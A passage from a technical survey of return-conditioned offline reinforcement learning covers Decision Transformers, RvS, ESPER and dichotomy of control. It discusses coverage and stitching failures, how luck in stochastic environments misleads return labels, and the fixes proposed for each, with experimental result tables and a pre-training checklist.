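*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* builds on this result. The bound grows with the fourth root of log |Π|, where Π is the set of policies the model can represent, so shrinking this set should reduce the miss. The proposed method does this by requiring higher targets to produce actions with higher estimated value, which removes a factor of about log |A| from log |Π| when there are |A| actions. The theoretical improvement is small, because the fourth root of that factor is only 1.3 with 18 actions. The paper also omits C, α and ε from the bound, so its argument applies only where coverage is good and luck is negligible.

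Exact coverage makes little sense when rewards are continuous, because hardly any two episodes have exactly the same return. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to this case by letting rewards vary slightly around their usual values and measuring coverage by the density of returns at the target. The gap between target and expected return then has two main parts, a small bias and an error from limited data that shrinks in proportion to H²/√n for n trajectories. This is faster than the fourth-root rate, but it requires stronger assumptions about the model and holds only as n becomes large.

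Their experiments show that the gap can be large. The policies they test take two targets, one for reward and one for accumulated safety cost, such as the penalty for leaving a permitted area. On nine simulated robot tasks with a target cost of 20, the average cost ranged from about 0.2 to 45, with two tasks above the target and seven below it. Wachi and colleagues then used cautious test runs to search for better targets. This kept the average cost under 20 on all nine tasks.

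### When useful returns almost never occur

Even in a deterministic environment, the data may contain almost no examples of the returns a user wants. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with one that has four states and a long horizon H. The first action leads either to a good state, where one action gives a reward of 1 per step, or to a mediocre state, where one action gives 0.5 per step. The behaviour policy takes the rewarded action with probability 0.1 in the good state and 0.5 in the mediocre one. Once it takes the other action, it receives no more reward in that episode.

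Suppose the target is 3. Reaching it in the good state takes three rewarded actions in a row, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. In the mediocre state it takes six, which has probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Most recorded episodes that returned 3 therefore went through the mediocre state, and so does the policy. The same is true of every whole-number target from 1 up to H/2, and the imbalance grows with the target.

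Only a target above H/2 makes the policy prefer the good state, because the mediocre state can't yield a return that high. But the behaviour policy earns such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), which is at most one in ten billion for an episode of H = 20 steps. A value-based method needs far less data, because it can learn from single steps that the right action in the good state gives a reward of 1 and can be repeated.

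With enough data, a policy asked for a return of 3 in this environment earns exactly 3 whichever path it takes. The example shows that return conditioning can be bad at finding high returns, which is a different fault from missing the target.

### Why return conditioning can't stitch

Return-conditioned policies are also weak at stitching, which means joining good parts of different trajectories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this weakness as the Decision Transformer's central limitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example. Some recorded episodes start in s₀, where the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random. One action leads to s₂, where these episodes always take the bad action and return 0. Other episodes start in s₁, go to s₂, take the good action and return 1.

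An agent that starts in s₀ could earn 1 by going to s₂ and taking the good action. The data contain both steps, but no recorded episode from s₀ earned 1, so there are no examples of that target in s₀. With a target of 0, the agent goes to s₂ half the time. Its target is still 0 when it arrives, so it takes the bad action. To take the good action, it would have to switch to a target of 1 in s₂, which the subtraction rule doesn't allow. Even with that switch, a Decision Transformer would fail, because its input includes the history, and every recorded episode that went from s₀ to s₂ continued with the bad action.

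Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove two theorems on this, both assuming deterministic transitions and data that include every action in every state. The first shows that for any method whose policy takes only the current state and target as input, there is an environment and dataset where the policy, asked for the best achievable return, misses it by at least 1/2. The proof uses the fact that the training data contain the state, return-to-go and action at each step, but not the reward. Two environments with different rewards can therefore produce identical training data, so the method learns the same policy in both and must fail in at least one.

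The second theorem covers Decision Transformers with any length of history. It assumes that a model given an unfamiliar input mixes the behaviours in its training data. If two recorded trajectories have the same return but different first actions, the model will sometimes choose the wrong first action when asked for a higher return than either trajectory earned. Neither theorem contradicts the earlier guarantee for deterministic environments, because the best achievable return has zero coverage in these datasets.

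### Experiments on coverage and stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The environment is deterministic, the goal is in the centre, and the data are 100 random walks of 400 steps that drift towards the top right. They compared return-conditioned policies (RvS and the Decision Transformer) with imitation and with two value-based methods, TD3+BC and Implicit Q-Learning, under three reward designs.

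1. The dense reward is 1 in the goal region and decreases gradually with distance. The return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning.
2. The sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The return-conditioned policies struggled, although any episode with a positive return at least shows where the goal is.
3. The "ring of fire" adds a reward of −1 in a ring around the goal. A random walk that finds the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so its total is negative. The return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return.

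The walks cover the same states in all three cases, and only how often high returns appear in the data changes. This supports the claim that return coverage matters separately from state coverage.

A second pair of experiments adds a wall and requires stitching. In the easy version, all episodes from the starting area move upwards, and other episodes show how to reach the goal from the left side. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed. In the hard version, some episodes from the starting area move right, and RvS failed too. RvS apparently succeeded in the easy version by copying the most common behaviour until it reached a region where the episodes led to the goal.

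They also compared the methods on D4RL datasets. The value-based methods did better on most of them, especially in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and the data rarely contain good complete routes. Return conditioning did better on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen in a robotic hand, where TD3+BC was unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the value-based methods recovered. All these tasks have deterministic dynamics, so luck can't explain the differences.

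A simpler alternative is to imitate only the top few percent of trajectories. Its theoretical guarantee is almost the same as for return conditioning, except that this method uses only the trajectories it keeps. Return conditioning can also learn from the rest, which helps if poor episodes contain useful information about how to act. Imitating the top trajectories also produces only one policy, so the user can't ask it for a different return.

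None of these comparisons tests whether the policies hit their targets. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports relevant results for RvS, with targets set 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. D4RL scores use nearly the same scale, so a policy that met its targets would score about 70, 90 and 110. The "medium" datasets come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-expert" datasets add episodes from an expert.

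| Dataset | Target 70 | Target 90 | Target 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Hopper, medium | 52 | 48 | 38 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65 | 96 | 107 |
| Walker, medium | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 65 | 69 | 106 |

With expert data, Hopper comes within about six points of each target. Without expert data, raising the target lowers the score on HalfCheetah and Hopper and barely changes it on Walker. Poor coverage is the most likely explanation, because the same robots follow high targets better when the data include expert episodes. It may also explain why HalfCheetah overshoots a target of 70 and Walker undershoots 90 even with expert data, since a mixture of mediocre and expert episodes probably contains few episodes with scores in between.

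### Adding stitched trajectories to the data

One remedy is to create the missing trajectories. Zhou and colleagues train a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward, and an imitation model to copy the behaviour policy. They use the two together to generate imagined episodes, with the imitation model choosing actions and the dynamics model predicting the results. The imitation model takes only the current state as input, so an imagined episode can start along one recorded path and switch to another where the two cross. They keep the imagined episodes whose predicted return is higher than any in the data, and train an ordinary return-conditioned policy on them.

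This extra work avoids a requirement of value-based methods called Bellman completeness. A value network has to be able to represent the result of every update made during learning, as well as the correct final values, and enlarging the network doesn't guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues construct a series of environments in which a return-conditioned network of fixed size can represent the best policy, but a comparable value network has to grow in proportion to the number of states. The advantage depends on having optimal trajectories in the data, which the imagined episodes should provide.

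In a maze test, half the recorded trajectories reached the goal by a detour, and the other half started along the direct route but stopped partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5 over four random seeds, compared with 57.2 for the Decision Transformer. The best competing value-based method averaged 77.9, but with a standard deviation of 41.9.

The data for three robot-arm tasks contained separate recordings of two phases, such as opening a drawer and taking out an object. The method completed the tasks in 48%, 51% and 68% of attempts, while the Decision Transformer never succeeded. Plain imitation succeeded in 7%, 38% and 61%, so most of the success on the third task came from the imitation model.

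Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem. Their filter could increase the effect of luck there, since the imagined episodes with the highest returns will tend to be the luckiest. Those episodes will also include some in which the model's errors raised the return. The final policy trains only on returns above the best recorded one, so it has no examples of how to earn lower returns. A user who wants control over the target would have to keep imagined episodes at all levels of return.

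### Asking for the best return the data support

Liu and colleagues keep the original trajectories and change the target instead. At each step, their method estimates the highest return-to-go that the behaviour policy could have produced from the current state and uses it as the target, which no longer has to fall by each reward received. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) also recommends predicting the target rather than subtracting rewards from it, because an agent that reaches a promising state with a low remaining target would otherwise aim for less than the state allows.

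In the two-step example, the highest recorded return from s₀ is 0, so the agent still picks its first action at random. But if it reaches s₂, the new target is 1 and it takes the good action. Its average return is therefore 1/2 instead of 0.

A further step removes the remaining error. The program works backwards through each trajectory and replaces each return-to-go with the reward plus the best return known from the next state, if that sum is higher. The episodes that went from s₀ to s₂ now have the label 1, and the agent always goes to s₂. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, H − 1 such passes recover the best policy the data can support. With that many passes, the relabelling resembles the backward calculation in value-based methods.

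Their first theorem is that even the version without relabelling does at least as well as any policy that follows the subtraction rule. The proof relies on return conditioning meeting its target exactly in a deterministic environment, so it doesn't apply to random ones. The gambling task from the previous section is a counterexample. A target of 5, the highest recorded return there, makes the policy take the worst gamble and average −5, while a fixed target of 1 gives −0.17. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method converges to can be arbitrarily bad in a random environment, and call this a fundamental limitation of return conditioning.

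The guarantee for finite data also requires coverage. From each relevant state, the behaviour policy must achieve the best return with probability at least c̃, and the new policy must not visit any state far more often than it appears in the data. The dataset must also be large enough to contain the best return from every state. For example, with 10 states, 10 steps and c̃ = 0.1, if each state appears in at least 5% of episodes at any step where it can occur, the formula requires about 1,500 trajectories for 95% confidence. The remaining error shrinks with the fourth root of N, as before. In the four-state environment with the good and mediocre states, c̃ would be tiny, so this guarantee would be as weak as the original one.

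In larger problems, a model has to estimate the best return. Liu and colleagues compare expectile and quantile regression for this. Expectile regression weights squared errors unevenly and can produce a return that never occurred in the data. Quantile regression weights absolute errors unevenly, and in a deterministic environment it recovers the best return exactly if the quantile is above 1 − c̃/2 and there is enough data. In a maze where 10% of trajectories reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 produced stitching and 0.85 did not. When only 1% reached the goal, 0.99 worked and 0.90 failed.

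Across nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the quantile version averaged 66.9, compared with 58.2 for RvS at the best of its three fixed targets. Adding the method to a Decision Transformer raised its average only from 74.7 to 76.5, while a transformer that also uses value estimates reached 89.8. In D4RL's medium-sized AntMaze, where stitching matters most, RvS and the Decision Transformer scored almost nothing, and the new versions stayed below 4 out of 100. Combining the method with value estimates raised the score to about 50. So choosing better targets helps, but most of the stitching in hard tasks still seems to come from learned values.

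Both remedies aim to make the agent perform better, not to make it meet a target. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't take a target from the user. Neither method deals with randomness, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) accordingly lists repairs for stitching separately from repairs for randomness.

### A checklist before training

A target return can appear often in the data even when no action achieves it on average. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* therefore defines a target as attainable in a given situation if some action has an expected return equal or arbitrarily close to it, assuming the best continuation whose value can be reliably estimated. In the lottery, the two actions have expected returns of 1 and 10, so a target of 100 is unattainable even though it appears in the data.

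Together with the theorems, this suggests the following checks.

1. Replay recorded actions from the same starting state in a simulator, and compare the results. Without a simulator, look for the same action in nearly the same state and see whether the rewards and next states agree. The share of steps that differ is an estimate of ε. If it is above 1/(3H), the theorem gives no assurance.
2. Find out whether the people or programs that produced the data knew something the agent won't be able to observe. If so, treat that information as luck.
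3. Count the recorded episodes that came acceptably close to the target, separately for each kind of starting state. Their share is an estimate of α, and it should be many times larger than εH. If it isn't, luck could account for much of the apparent success.
4. Look at what else happened after the actions that led to the target. If the same actions often led to much lower returns, the target probably isn't attainable on average.
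5. Repeat the count partway through episodes, using the return-to-go. A target that is well covered at the start may leave a remainder that is rare in the states the agent reaches later.
6. If no episode reached the target, don't expect the model to extrapolate. Use a value-based method or add stitched trajectories, and then check the coverage again.
7. Make sure the program will receive each reward at run time. Otherwise it can't subtract rewards from the target, and the theorem's third condition fails.
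8. If only one high level of performance is needed, train a policy on the top few percent of trajectories as a comparison. Return conditioning is harder to justify if this simpler policy does just as well.

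## Conditioning on the average return of similar behaviour

In the gambling task, a play of a₁ that returned 1 and one that returned −6 were the same decision with different luck, but return conditioning labels them differently. If both were instead labelled −2.5, the average return of a₁, then only plays of a₂ would be labelled 1, and a policy with a target of 1 would always take a₂. Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, a method that learns such labels. It sorts recorded trajectories into groups that differ in behaviour but not in luck, then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its group.

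If an episode has only one decision, one can group trajectories by action. This doesn't work in longer episodes, because hardly any two trajectories contain the same actions, and the actions depend on earlier chance events. ESPER therefore needs a general test of whether a grouping depends on luck.

### Labels that carry no information about luck

Let I(τ) be a label computed from a whole trajectory τ, such as its return or the number of its group. Let h be the history up to the present state, a the next action and s′ the state that follows. The label is an *environment-invariant statistic* if, at every step and for every value z of the label,

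P(s′ | h, a, I(τ) = z) = P(s′ | h, a),

with both probabilities taken under the behaviour policy. This means that if you know the history and the action, learning the label doesn't help you predict the next state. The label can still carry a lot of information about which actions the agent took.

If the next state in the gambling task shows what the machine paid, the return fails the test, because a₁ pays out half the time overall but every time in episodes that returned 1. The label "took a₁" passes, because the machine still pays half the time in episodes with that label.

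By Theorem 2.1 of Paster and colleagues, the policy achieves z in every episode if and only if z passes this test. This holds when z occurs in the data and the policy has learned exactly how often each action followed each history among trajectories with label z.

If z passes the test, every trajectory the policy generates has label z. By assumption, the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the recorded trajectories with label z. Because z passes the test, the environment's responses in those trajectories, P(s′ | h, a, z), also have the same probabilities as at run time, P(s′ | h, a). The policy therefore generates trajectories with the same probabilities as the recorded ones, all of which have label z.

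The "only if" half holds only in a weaker form, as an example shows. Suppose the only available first action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁ the episode ends with a return of 10. In s₂ the behaviour policy takes an action that returns 4 half the time and one that returns 0 the other half. Let z mean "returned at least 4". A policy conditioned on z always takes the better action in s₂, so it achieves z in every episode. But z fails the test, because two thirds of the recorded episodes labelled z went through s₁, and the first action leads there only half the time.

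A policy conditioned on z achieves z every time if z never rules out a next state that the environment could produce. A return of 1 in the gambling task violates even this weaker condition, because it rules out a loss after a₁.

### From return to expected return

The full test matters because it also fixes the average. If the policy's trajectories have the same probabilities as the recorded ones with label z, then they have the same average return:

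expected return of the policy under z = average return of the recorded trajectories with label z.

The weaker condition doesn't guarantee this. In the example with s₁ and s₂, the recorded episodes that returned at least 4 have an average return of 8, because more than half of them went through s₁. The policy goes through s₁ only half the time and earns 7 on average.

ESPER uses the average on the right-hand side as the command. An ordinary return-conditioned policy with a target of g acts as the agent did in episodes that returned g, whereas ESPER acts as the agent did in groups of episodes that returned g *on average*. In the ideal case, its expected return therefore equals the target, which makes its policy consistent in the sense defined earlier. Schmidhuber also suggested using the average return as the command in probabilistic environments, but he left open how to find the average for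 each recorded episode.

The return of a single episode can still be far from the target. In the gambling task, a₀ has an average return of −5, so ESPER plays a₀ when the target is −5. Each episode then returns either 5 or −15.

The new labels also make it safer to ask for the highest value in the data. In the lottery, the highest recorded return is 100, but the highest average is 10, which the agent can actually earn.

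### How ESPER learns the groups

ESPER trains several networks in three stages.

1. *Clustering.* One network reads a whole trajectory and assigns it to a group, or cluster. A second network predicts each action from what came before it and the cluster. A third, the dynamics model, predicts each next state from the history, the action and the cluster.
2. *Averaging.* Another network learns to predict the return from the cluster. Because it minimizes squared error, its best prediction is the cluster's average return.
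3. *Training the policy.* The policy learns to predict the recorded actions, as in ordinary return conditioning, but with the cluster averages as labels instead of the recorded returns.

The difficult stage is the clustering. Averaged over the data, the clustering network maximizes

β₁ · log P(a | past, cluster) − β₂ · log P(s′ | past, a, cluster),

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights that the user chooses. The first term rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions. The second penalizes clusters that help the dynamics model predict what the environment does next. Meanwhile, the dynamics model trains to predict the next state as well as it can, using the cluster if that helps. Training of this kind, in which one network improves at another's expense, is called adversarial.

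Both terms are necessary. If the clustering network only had to help predict actions, it could give every trajectory its own cluster, and the cluster averages would be the recorded returns. If it only had to avoid helping the dynamics model, it could put every trajectory in one cluster. The policy would then have only one target and would copy the behaviour policy.

Knowing the cluster can never make a perfect dynamics model's predictions worse on average. The penalty is therefore smallest when the cluster does not change the predictions, which is the condition in the theorem.

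### The clusters in the gambling task

The gambling task is small enough to compare possible clusterings by hand. The table shows how many bits of information each label gives about the action, and how many it gives about the payout once the action is known. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

| Label on the trajectory | Information about the action | Information about luck |
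|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0 | 0 |
| The return | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| The action | 1.58 | 0 |
| The action and the payout | 1.58 | 0.67 |

Without a label, the uncertainty about which of the three equally likely actions the agent took is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Labelling by return leaves some of this uncertainty, because a return of 1 could come from a₁ or a₂. It also fully reveals the payout, which is decided by a coin toss in the two thirds of episodes where the agent gambled. Labelling by action removes all uncertainty about the action and reveals nothing about the result of the coin toss, so it is the best choice for any positive weights β₁ and β₂.

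With enough clusters available, ideal training therefore produces one cluster per action.

| Cluster | Recorded returns | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Plays of a₀ | 5 and −15 | −5 |
| Plays of a₁ | 1 and −6 | −2.5 |
| Plays of a₂ | 1 | 1 |

The winning plays of a₁ now have the label −2.5, so they no longer count as examples of how to earn 1. With a target of 1, the policy always takes a₂. All three targets are consistent, and only returns outside the range from −5 to 1 are impossible for the agent to earn on average.

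Coarser clusters would also pass the test. If both gambles were in one cluster, its average return would be −3.75, and a policy asked for −3.75 would mix the two gambles and earn that on average. The policy would be consistent, but the user would have fewer targets to choose from.

### What the experiments found

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with the value-based method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), on the three tasks introduced earlier. *ACT* (2023), a later paper that reuses the dataset for the puzzle game 2048, describes that dataset as 5 million steps from a mixture of a random policy and an expert trained with reinforcement learning. Each episode of 2048 has a return of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

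| Task | ESPER | Return conditioning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

ESPER had the best score on both games and tied with CQL on the gambling task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the tendency to imitate luck as a fundamental limitation that value-based methods don't share. ESPER's results suggest that this limitation comes from labelling trajectories with their own returns, since ESPER still trains its policy by supervised learning but mostly avoids the problem.

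In the paper's text, the ordinary return-conditioned policy can achieve at most 0.2 on Connect Four, but in its results table the policy achieves 0.80. The opponent makes its characteristic mistake with 20% probability, so 0.2 may describe a policy that always relies on this mistake. ESPER does better either way, by 0.19 according to the table and 0.79 according to the text, so the size of the improvement on this task is uncertain.

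The clusters that ESPER learned help explain its scores. Paster and colleagues report on their project page that the clusters correspond to random and expert behaviour in 2048, and to winning and losing behaviour in Connect Four. In 2048, therefore, ESPER mostly has to recognize which trajectories came from the expert, which return conditioning can't do from the result alone. Suppose the expert won 80% of its games, the random policy won 20%, and both played the same number of games. A fifth of the recorded wins would then come from random play, and a policy asked for a return of 1 would imitate those too.

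Data that mix two very different policies are relatively easy to cluster, because the policies can be told apart by their actions. Useful clusters would be harder to find if all the data came from one policy whose good and bad decisions were scattered across its episodes.

Paster and colleagues also varied the target and plotted the average return over many trials. On all three tasks, ESPER's returns followed the target much more closely than the ordinary policy's. On the gambling task, they report that ESPER can achieve any possible return. Because the plots show averages, they measure consistency, not how close single episodes came to the target. The difference is large in 2048, where a policy with an expected return of 0.8 returns either 0 or 1 in every episode, so the target is effectively a probability of winning.

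The lottery also shows why ESPER, unlike return conditioning, improved with more data. Suppose the cluster for a₁ contains only five plays. There is about a 5% chance that at least one of them won. The cluster's average is then at least 20, and a user who asks for the highest label gets the bad gamble. With 1,000 plays, the average is almost certain to be far below 10, so the sure payment has the highest label.

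Finally, Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the simulated robots of D4RL and found that it performed about as well as the Decision Transformer. These environments are deterministic, so every label passes the test, including the return, and ESPER can't be expected to improve on return conditioning. The experiment is a check that the extra networks don't do much harm.

### Problems with learning the clusters

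Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER depends on a learned dynamics model and that adversarial training can be unstable. These problems are related because the clustering network is penalised only for information that the dynamics model uses. If the model is too weak to detect that a cluster contains mostly lucky episodes, the cluster's average return will be too high and the policy's return will fall short of it. With image observations or long episodes, predicting the next state may be harder than the original task of choosing actions.

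Ordinary return conditioning needs no dynamics model and has no such balance to maintain. ESPER also requires the user to choose the weights β₁ and β₂. A penalty that is too small leaves information about luck in the clusters, and one that is too large can push the network towards clusters that contain little information about behaviour. The training loss doesn't directly reveal either fault. A user can check for luck by training two new dynamics models, one with the cluster as an input and one without, and comparing how well they predict the next state on held-out data.

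### An error in the first version of the theorem

An earlier version of the theorem covered policies that take only the current state and the label as input. Yang and colleagues disproved it with an example in which the agent makes two successive choices, each either 0 or 1. The data contain all four sequences equally often. One cluster contains 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. Both pass the test because the environment is deterministic.

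A policy conditioned on the first cluster should make the same choice twice. The second state doesn't show the first choice, so the policy has to remember it. In this cluster's trajectories, the agent chose 0 and 1 equally often at each step, so a policy without memory chooses at random both times, and half of its episodes belong to the other cluster. The final version of the paper corrects the theorem by giving the policy the full history, as in the statement above.

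Yang and colleagues also prove that a policy without memory can still have the right average return. This holds if rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, and the label adds no information about them once the state and action are known. In the example, suppose each choice of 1 earns a reward of 1. The first cluster then has returns of 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The policy without memory sometimes gets a return of 1, which no trajectory in the cluster did, but its average is also 1. The averages match because the policy visits each state and takes each action as often as the cluster's trajectories did, and the expected return depends only on those frequencies. Leaving out the history can therefore change the spread of returns without affecting consistency.

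### Random rewards and blended behaviour

Yang and colleagues make two further criticisms of ESPER. One is that it doesn't account for random rewards. The theorem and the dynamics model deal only with the next state, so ESPER can't detect luck that affects the reward but not the state. If every play in the gambling task led to the same final state whatever the machine paid, a cluster of winning plays of a₀ would pass the test and be labelled 5. A policy asked for 5 would then play a₀ again and average −5. The natural fix is to make the dynamics model predict rewards as well as states, or to include the latest reward in the state.

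Their other criticism is that the policy receives only the average return of a cluster, so it can't distinguish between clusters with the same average. In the earlier four-state example, ESPER could put the coin toss and the longer route in separate clusters, but both would have the label 1. A policy with a target of 1 would then sometimes toss the coin, and a user couldn't ask for the certain return instead. Ordinary return conditioning does better here, since it always takes the longer route when asked for 1.

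In the ideal case, this blending doesn't change the average return. If two clusters with the same average return each pass the test, they also pass it when combined. But blending can cause serious problems if the network outputs a single average action. For example, if one cluster steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, with equal returns, the network may steer straight at the obstacle. Conditioning the policy on the cluster itself instead of its average return would avoid this.

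### When the environment differs from the data

The theorem also assumes that P(s′ | h, a) in the data matches the environment's response when the new policy acts. This fails if whoever produced the data had information that the agent lacks. In the earlier example, where the expert knew which box held the prize, the label "opened box 1" passes the test and has an average return of 1, but the agent earns 0 on average. The dynamics model can't detect this, because its training data doesn't include the hidden information.

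An opponent in a game can cause a similar problem. ESPER treats the opponent as part of the environment and averages over its moves, which is only correct if the opponent plays the same way at run time as in the training data. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) trained ESPER on a mixture of near-random and near-optimal Connect Four play, then tested it against four opponents of different strengths. Its average returns against them were 0.44, 0, −0.42 and −0.98. The paper attributes the poor results to overfitting to the opponents in the data.

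The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ESPER because the target was fixed at 1, the return for a win. The average return in every cluster of the mixed data may have been lower, so the policy may have received a target it had never seen in training. Even so, the results show that the 0.99 in the original experiment depended on an opponent whose habits stayed the same.

*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* replaces the average as the label with the return the agent can secure against the worst opponent moves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this label is accurate only if the game has deterministic transitions. If the game also involves chance, such as dice or shuffled cards, the label has to average over the chance events while assuming the worst about the opponent, so a method must distinguish between the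 two. ESPER's test can't do this, because it treats everything that follows the agent's action as chance.

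## Conditioning on a learned variable free of environment randomness

ESPER gives the policy only the average return of a group of trajectories, so the policy can't distinguish between two groups with the same average. Yang and colleagues avoid this in dichotomy of control (DoC) by conditioning the policy on a learned variable z that summarizes what happens later in the episode. They require z to be free of randomness in the rewards as well as in the transitions.

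### The objective

The mutual information between two variables, written I(x; y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if they are independent. DoC trains two networks together. An encoder reads a recorded episode and outputs z, and a policy predicts each recorded action from z and the history h, which includes the present state. The networks minimize the average of

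−Σ log π(a | h, z)

subject to two constraints at every step:

I(r; z | h, a) = 0 and I(s′; z | h, a) = 0.

If you know the history and the action, also knowing z should not help you predict the next reward or the next state. In the lottery, z may encode that the agent took a₁, but not that a₁ gave a reward of 100.

Strictly, the constraint has to cover the reward and the next state together. Suppose each depends on its own coin toss, and z records whether the two tosses matched. Then z doesn't help predict either toss alone, so separate constraints on the reward and the next state would both hold, but no agent can make the tosses match. Yang and colleagues' training penalty rules this case out because it applies to the reward and next state as a pair.

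### Estimating the constraint by contrast

Nobody knows the true probabilities in the constraint, so DoC estimates them with a third network, f. It scores how well a reward and next state fit a given history, action and z. During training, f learns to give the recorded pair (r, s′) a higher score than pairs (r̃, s̃′) drawn at random from the dataset, which is why the method is called contrastive. The encoder and policy minimize the sum over steps of

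−log π(a | h, z) + λ · [f(r, s′, z, h, a) − log E exp f(r̃, s̃′, z, h, a)],

while f maximizes the part in brackets. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes luck in z.

When f is optimal, the bracket averages to I(r, s′; z | h, a) plus a constant that doesn't depend on z, so the encoder can lower this average only by removing information about luck from z. The constant reflects how much the history and action alone reveal about the outcome. Its size is unknown, so the value of the penalty doesn't show how much information about luck remains in z. A user could estimate that amount by training a second scoring network without z and subtracting its result.

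This is adversarial training, as in ESPER, and a weak f will miss some of the luck. A finite λ also makes the constraint soft, so the encoder may keep a little luck in z if removing it would make the actions harder to predict.

### Why the usual variational penalty falls short

Several earlier methods also condition a policy on a learned summary z of the future, but they limit its content with the penalty used in variational autoencoders. The encoder again computes z from the recorded future. At run time the future is unknown, so the agent samples z from a second network, the prior, which predicts the distribution of z from the starting state alone. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior's.

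Yang and colleagues describe the choice of β as a "lose-lose" trade-off. If β is 1 or more, z can hold too little information about the actions, and different behaviours merge into one. If β is smaller, z encodes some of the environment's randomness, and the policy can't reproduce what z describes.

A short calculation shows where the trade-off comes from. With the best possible prior, the average KL divergence equals all the information that z carries about the episode. This total is the sum of the information about actions, I_act, and the information about luck, I_luck. If the other networks are also as good as possible, the two losses are

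variational loss = constant − (1 − β) · I_act + β · I_luck,

DoC loss = constant − I_act + λ · I_luck.

With β above 1, information about actions raises the variational loss, so the best z carries no information. With β at 0.01, information about actions counts 99 times as much as information about luck. Between these extremes, the trade-off is less severe than "lose-lose" suggests. The two losses are proportional when λ = β/(1 − β), so in this ideal case a variational penalty with β = 0.5 is equivalent to DoC with λ = 1. DoC's practical advantage is that a user can make λ large without weakening the incentive to learn about actions. In the variational loss, that incentive disappears as β approaches 1.

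In principle, even a small β would keep luck out of z, since future luck doesn't help to predict an action once the history is known. In practice, a network may learn any z that predicts well. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers at a traffic light. Attentive drivers stop on red and go on green, and a few inattentive ones do the opposite. An encoder could use z to record either whether the driver stopped or whether the driver was attentive. Either z predicts every action in the data perfectly, because the policy also sees the light. At run time, however, the agent draws z before it knows the light's colour. If the light is red half the time, a car whose z records stopping does the wrong thing half the time, while one whose z records attention behaves as the recorded drivers did.

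The damage can be large in realistic data. Igl and colleagues trained driving policies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic. A policy with an ordinary learned z collided in 35% of test segments, compared with 5.4% for a similar policy without z and 1.2% in the recordings. They reduced collisions to 4.2% by running the policy during training with z drawn from the prior and penalizing behaviour that a second network could distinguish from the recordings. This method requires a simulator, whereas DoC needs only the fixed dataset.

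### A driving agent with a weak penalty

Yang and colleagues give SPLT as an example of a method whose β is too small. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose SPLT in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. It learns one latent variable for the agent's plan and another for how the world responds. Villaflor and colleagues set β between 0.0001 and 0.01 because powerful networks tend not to use latent variables under a stronger penalty. The encoders for both variables take the same stretch of recording as input, including what the other cars did, so the plan variable can encode luck. According to Yang and colleagues, this only moves the problem from the return to the latent variable.

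SPLT has a second defence at run time. It combines every plan with every world response, up to 256 pairs, predicts the return of each pair, and chooses the plan whose worst predicted return is highest. A plan that relies on the car ahead speeding up gets a low score when paired with a response in which that car brakes.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation where the agent follows another car. Half the time the other car brakes hard at the last moment, and the agent can't tell in advance whether it will.

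| Policy | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the other car braked. With the best controller's average as its target, it scored about ten points less than that controller in the test. SPLT nearly matched the controller, so its search seems to make up for luck in the plan variable, at least in this task. In a harder driving simulation with more varied traffic, a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target scored slightly higher than SPLT (70.4 against 68.5). SPLT always looks for the best worst case, so a user can't ask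 it for a particular return.

### The consistency theorem

Let V(z) be the average return of the recorded episodes with label z. Yang and colleagues call the policy consistent for z if its average return when conditioned on z is also V(z). They prove, under three assumptions, that the policy is consistent for every z that occurs in the data.

- After any recorded history and action, rewards and next states have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment.
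- Training is perfect, so the policy reproduces the exact action frequencies for each z, and V(z) is the exact average.
- The constraints on z hold exactly.

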